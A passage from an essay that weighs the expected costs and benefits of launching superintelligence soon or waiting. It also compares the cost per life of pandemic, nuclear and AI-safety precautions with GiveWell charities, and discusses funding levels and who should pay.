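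Earlier generations could have used the same reasoning. If someone in 1500 had discovered an elixir with a 50% chance of ending ageing and a 50% chance of killing everyone on Earth, the simple model would have favoured taking it. The model would have given no weight to the possibility that we would never exist. Someone with a strict person-affecting view can accept this, but most of us are glad that nobody had the choice.

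Failure could also be worse than death. A superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, might keep everyone else alive in misery, but in the models every failure is a quick death. If failure meant 1,400 years of life, each as bad as a year after success would be good, the limit in the simple model would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom mentions the opposite possibility, that an AI with the wrong goals might leave many people alive, which would make a higher chance of losing control tolerable.

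### The old, the young and those who refuse

An average also hides a conflict between young and old. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so waiting a year barely reduces their life expectancy, and nearly any improvement in safety makes the wait worthwhile. For an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying this year, the wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from launching by almost 5 percentage points. If research lowers that risk by 1 point a year, waiting is in the 20-year-old's interest but not the 80-year-old's.

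Bostrom accepts this and adds that people who are sick or poor also have less to lose from an early launch. Many philosophers think we should give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, and he argues that doing so would favour launching sooner. On a contrary view, a life is full after about 70 years, so dying young is a great misfortune but living to 900 is no great gain. The young then have most to lose, and the best launch date is much later. Bostrom thinks this view appeals to us mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it is little help in judging whether a nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as a thirtieth.

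The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't address consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, even when the odds are good. Häggström accepts that requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He expects most people to reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

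That is his guess, and people might answer differently if they were old or ill. In response to a similar complaint, Bostrom has said that a patient can use an analysis of the odds and still make the final decision, and that his paper leaves open who should decide about AI. His response defends the paper, but it doesn't give a company the right to act on the results.

A ban needs defending too, since an 80-year-old who would gladly take the gamble will die without it. But the 80-year-old loses a chance of a treatment that doesn't yet exist, while a launch could kill people who never agreed to it and would have lived for decades. Most of us think imposing a risk of death on people takes a stronger reason than withholding a possible benefit. A majority vote would make the launch more legitimate but would still expose the minority to a risk they had refused.

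### Safer ways to the same cure

The surgery comparison assumes that nothing else will save the patient. But ordinary research, perhaps helped by AI systems much weaker than superintelligence, might also slow or reverse ageing. Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting longer. In the scenario where the technology is ready now and the risk starts at 50%, he calculates that the best pause is 1.3 years. If other medicine had already cut death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate and 14.9 years at 1.5%.

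He treats this as a variation on the main model and gives no probability for it, though the probability makes a large difference. If people now alive had a 50% chance of 1,400-year lives without superintelligence, their life expectancy would already be 720 years, and the limit in the simple model would fall to 49%. He doubts that weaker AI will lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. Treatments designed by a superintelligence might need trials too.

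### What decides between caution and haste

The table shows how far the limit for launching now or never falls when we change one assumption of the simple model at a time.

| Assumption | Launching raises the average if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| Success gives everyone 1,400 years | 97% |
| Failure is as bad as success is good | 49% |
| Other medicine has a 50% chance of the same success | 49% |
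| People discount future years at 3% | 44% |
| Success adds only 20 years | 33% |
| Only 1 person in 100 gets the 1,400 years | 25% |

None of these changes alone brings the limit below 10%, the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid, but together they can. The limit is about 8% if success adds only 20 years, other medicine has an even chance of adding the same 20, and people discount at 3%. The last row shows how an average can mislead, because a 20% risk would still raise it even though 99 people in 100 would be risking their lives and gaining nothing.

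How much safer a delay would make us matters more than the choice between now and never. At a 10% risk, waiting a year is justified on deaths alone if it removes 7% of the danger. That seems possible if researchers use the year well, and unlikely if the pause sends the same work elsewhere, but nobody has measured it. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% has little reason to wait more than a few months. Counting future generations would justify waiting as long as the delay made humanity even slightly safer. On the estimate of 625 quadrillion possible people, lowering the risk by only 1 in 10 billion would justify accepting a year's deaths.

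The argument for haste applies only to precautions that cause delay. Most of the measures Shulman and Thornley propose, such as better protective equipment, need not delay anything. If people now alive might live for another 1,400 years, they have up to 35 times as much to lose in a pandemic or a nuclear war, so those precautions are worth more to them than the usual calculations imply.

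## Is this the best way to save lives, and who should pay?

A precaution can be worth more than it costs and still be a poor way to save lives, because the same money might save more people elsewhere. A cost-benefit test doesn't compare the precaution with bednets or vaccines. For that comparison, we need the cost per expected life saved, counting people everywhere.

### The price of a life

Shulman and Thornley expect their package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years (*What would a government pay to protect people now alive?*). Suppose it costs the full $400 billion and the catastrophe it guards against would kill 5 billion people. If it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million expected lives at $80,000 each. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, which they think more likely, it saves 25 million at $16,000 each. The measures they list add up to only about $320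 billion, which would reduce the cost per life by a fifth in both cases.

Some charities save lives for much less. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* estimates that, on average over its grants from 2022 to 2024, its recommended programmes saved a life for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (bednets). Compared with the midpoint of $4,500, the package costs about 18 times as much per life on the cautious assumption and three and a half times as much on the preferred one. To match the charities, it would have to cut the risk by about 1.8 percentage points, which is nearly all of the 1.85% risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade.

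Counting years of life instead of lives widens the gap. Malaria mostly kills children under five, who might otherwise live another 60 years, while the average person has about 40 left. Saving a year of life therefore costs about $75 through the charities and between $400 and $2,000 through the package.

Rich countries spend far more than either to protect their own citizens. Transport Scotland's *Table 9* values preventing a death on British roads at about £2.4 million. NICE, the body that decides which medicines the health service in England should pay for, now accepts a cost of £25,000 to £35,000 for a year of life in full health, up from £20,000 to £30,000.

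| What the money buys | Cost or value per life |
|---|---|
| GiveWell's top charities | $3,500–5,500 |
| The package, if it cuts the risk by 0.5 points | $16,000 |
| The package, if it cuts the risk by 0.1 points | $80,000 |
| The same, counting only American lives | $2.2 million |
| British road safety | £2.4 million |
| US transport rules | $14.2 million |

The relevant comparison depends on whose money it is. A government that decides against the package is unlikely to spend the savings on bednets. The United States, for example, cut its foreign aid in 2025, and GiveWell made 25 grants worth $53 million to fill some of the gaps. A government's realistic alternatives are roads, hospitals and lower taxes, and the package compares well with those. A donor can choose bednets, and one who cares equally about everyone now alive should, on these figures, prefer them to the package as a whole.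 A contractualist may agree for a different reason, because Rethink Priorities thinks nets improve some people's chances by more (*May small risks and small costs to many people be added together?*).

The charities could not absorb $400 billion at their current cost per life saved, though. Spending $40 billion a year at $4,500 per life would mean saving almost 9 million people a year, but according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, about 4.3 million children under five die each year in low-income and lower-middle-income countries.

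The evidence for nets and malaria medicine is also better. Many good studies have measured how well they work, whereas the 0.1 and 0.5 points are judgements about events that have never happened. People who hope to save the most lives in expectation can accept that a precaution will probably save nobody, but they should still worry more about an estimate that nobody can check.

### Is longtermism needed?

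Lewis reached a similar conclusion in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, the 2018 estimate that counted only present people. He estimated an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. He thought this compared well with what rich countries pay for extra health care but badly with the best global health charities. He added that it would be suspicious if work against extinction were the most cost-effective option even for people who give no weight to future generations. But if it is merely good on that view and far better on others, someone unsure which view is right has more reason to support it.

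The $9,200 probably makes the work look worse than Lewis's own assumptions imply. He expected $1 billion to save about 330,000 years of life, or one for every $3,000. The $9,200 is higher because it is an average of costs, which gives a lot of weight to cases in which the money achieves little. Someone who wants to save as many years as possible should use the $3,000, which is equivalent to roughly $100,000 per life. That is close to the package's $80,000 but doesn't confirm it, since Lewis also had to assume how much the money would lower the risk.

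The blogger Scott Alexander was more optimistic in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), arguing that people who care about the far future and people who plan carefully for the next hundred years will nearly always support the same projects. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice between lifting 1 billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who counts only present people would value each option at 100 million lives, while a longtermist would much rather remove the risk of war.

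Alexander doubted that real choices look like this. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save about 7,000 expected lives, and charities like those GiveWell recommends could save that many for $30 million. He didn't believe anyone was asking for $30 million for so small a reduction, partly because nobody can calculate such small effects reliably and partly because the money could probably achieve much more.

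Shulman and Thornley's package costs $400 million for each one-in-a-million cut in the risk on their cautious assumption, and $80 million on their preferred one. Both figures are well above Alexander's $30 million. So a longtermist might favour the whole package over malaria charities while a donor who counts only present people would not. Alexander expected this disagreement to be rare, and for small grants it may be.

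In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated the cost of saving a life, counting only present lives. His estimates were $375 through work on AI, $1,000 through work on pandemics and $1,250 through preventing nuclear war, against $4,500 for global health. He considered these figures too rough to show a clear winner, though they appear to support Alexander. He also estimated that work on animal welfare does as much good as saving a human life for $450. He concluded that anyone who puts existential risk far above every other cause probably needs to care about future people too.

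Lifland's AI figure is very optimistic. At $375 per life, the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI would save about 27 million expected lives, which is equivalent to lowering the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume that their whole $400 billion package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by less than a third as much.

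The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to Alexander, accepted that preventing catastrophes is enormously important even for someone who cares only about the next twenty years. But he called any agreement between the two camps fragile, since it could end as more money arrived or the evidence changed. He also feared that people who cared only about the present might hear how much they stood to gain from AI and try to speed up its development.

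Several inputs to these estimates have changed. The world's population has grown from 7.6 billion to more than 8 billion. Lewis assumed a 1% chance of extinction spread evenly over a century, while the experts surveyed in 2026 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is fast, though catastrophe there meant the deaths of a tenth of humanity, not extinction. They also thought some of the risk would come before 2030, when most people now alive could still benefit from a precaution. If the yearly risk were ten times what Lewis assumed, and $1 billion still removed a hundredth of it, the cost of saving a year of life would fall from $3,000 to $300. But another $1 billion is less likely to remove a hundredth of the risk now, because much more money is already going to the same work.

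### Why the first billions do the most

The first people to work on a neglected danger can pick the cheapest and most promising projects. Later money has to go to projects that cost more, achieve less, or overlap with earlier ones. A commenter on Lifland's essay guesses that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk does a great deal of good, and that each dollar added after tens of billions does 10 to 100 times less. A donor who cares only about present people could then easily prefer to fund bednets.

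Nobody has measured how fast the returns fall, but an example shows how much it matters. Suppose $400 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 points, and the fall in risk for smaller amounts follows

fall in risk = 0.0167 × ln(1 + x)

where x is the spending in billions of dollars and ln is the natural logarithm. Beyond the first few billion, each doubling of spending then buys about the same further fall in risk.

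| Total spending | Fall in risk | Average cost per life | Cost of saving one more life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.012 points | $1,700 | $2,400 |
| $10 billion | 0.040 points | $5,000 | $13,000 |
| $100 billion | 0.077 points | $26,000 | $121,000 |
| $400 billion | 0.1 points | $80,000 | $481,000 |

On this curve, saving another life costs less than GiveWell's $4,500 until spending reaches about $2.8 billion. After that, a donor who counts only present people should switch to the charities. So Alexander could be right about the best few projects and Lewis about a large programme.

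Returns fall in global health too. In 2025 GiveWell funded programmes that it estimated to be at least eight times as good as its benchmark, and the average dollar did about twice as well as that minimum. It has since lowered the minimum to six times. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, and warned that the extra money would do less good per dollar. It also said in its announcement, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), that it would now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, twice its previous limit. That is still a quarter of what a year of healthy life costs under the package on the preferred assumption.

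### What governments and donors spend now

Pandemics get the most money. The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from ASPR, the American agency that prepares for health emergencies, reports that four federal health agencies had $6.7 billion in 2025 for vaccines, drugs, tests and related work. This is less than a quarter of the roughly $30 billion a year in Shulman and Thornley's package, though the two figures cover different things. The official figure includes preparations for anthrax, chemical attacks and radiation, and leaves out military programmes.

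The four agencies estimate that they need $66.9 billion from 2025 to 2029, and would get only half of that if funding stayed level. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* puts the request for the last three of those years at $53.5 billion, compared with $20 billion at current levels. The agencies didn't consider what else the government could do with the money, so the shortfall doesn't show that all of the money would be well spent. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supplies, complained to CIDRAP that the document contains no coherent plan for an emergency.

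ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* proposes $3.3 billion for the agency itself, $355 million less than the year before. Funding for the office that develops new vaccines and drugs would fall from $1.05 billion to $654 million, although about $105 million of that cut is salaries moved to another part of the budget. A $240 million programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies would end. Another $317 million would go mainly to making more medicines and their ingredients in the United States.

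There is no agreed total for nuclear war to compare with these figures. Much of the work to prevent it consists of diplomacy, inspections and changes to military procedure, which governments rarely budget for separately. Whether to include the cost of the weapons themselves depends on whether one thinks they deter war or make it more likely. Shulman and Thornley expect the measures they propose to cost at most $1 billion a year.

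Spending on AI safety has changed the most. Shulman and Thornley put it below $100 million a year. The donors listed in the 2026 *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give around $1.8 billion in 2026, with more than half coming from Coefficient Giving each year. Many of the entries are best guesses, and a few grants may appear twice. The 2026 total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme covers cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people in addition to model safety.

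The list leaves out governments and AI companies. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, so the full amount could be much larger.

Donors alone therefore expect to give more in 2026 than the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley proposed for AI. This weakens the argument that the cheapest opportunities are still unfunded. Some may remain, because new AI systems give researchers new things to study, and money spent on one problem may leave another untouched. But a donor can no longer assume that an extra $1 million for AI safety will do as much as it would have in 2018. Funding for pandemic work is further below the level Shulman and Thornley recommend, and private donors may not close the gap. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that one of the larger AI safety donors gave about 86% of its money to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

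### Who should pay?

Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from benefiting and one person's benefit takes nothing away from anyone else's. A lower risk of global catastrophe fits this description almost perfectly. If the United States prevents a pandemic that would have killed 5 billion people, it protects Brazil and Indonesia whether or not they contributed.

Americans make up about 4% of the world's people, so they account for only about 181,500 of the 5 million expected lives that the package would save on the cautious assumption. A government that counts only its own citizens ignores the other 96% and will spend too little. With a VSL of $7 million, a 7% discount rate and the example curve above, the United States acting alone should spend about $107 billion. Spending the full $400 billion would still pass a cost-benefit test, since it would bring Americans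 benefits worth $646 billion, but the last $293 billion would add only about $141 billion of those benefits. If the whole world shared the cost, and we valued each life outside the United States at $1 million, it would be worth spending about $515 billion.

Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the United States would lose $354 billion by paying for it alone. Assuming a VSL of $4 million, the measure is worth about $503 billion to the European Union's 450 million people, which brings the total benefit to $1.15 trillion. If the two split the cost in proportion to their benefits, the United States pays $562 billion and gains a net $84 billion, while the European Union pays $438 billion and gains a net $65 billion.

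Neither would pay for this measure alone, so both have a reason to reach a deal. The cost of a cheaper measure can be harder to share. The United States would gain from the $400 billion package even if it paid for everything, so other countries may wait for it to do so. An agreement can avoid this if each country promises to pay only if the others do. But with nearly 200 countries, each small one can still hope that the rest will go ahead without it.

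How the members divide the bill also matters. Splitting $1 trillion equally among 9 billion people would cost each about $111. For someone in a very poor country with a VSL of $200,000, the reduction in risk is worth only about $56, so an equal split would leave that person worse off. Dividing the cost in proportion to benefits avoids this and puts most of the bill on rich countries.

Shulman and Thornley point out that individuals face the same problem as governments. Many people would gain from a safer world, but anyone who campaigns for it bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians also have little to gain while few voters know about the risks. This helps explain why private donors, who are willing to spend their own money for other people's sake, have funded so much of the early work.

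The companies that create the danger from AI could pay. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A levy of about a third of 1% on that would raise the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley propose for AI safety. It seems fairer to charge the people who expect to profit from a risk than everyone who has to live with it. But a flat levy would not reward a company for being careful, and if only one country imposed it, some investment might move abroad.
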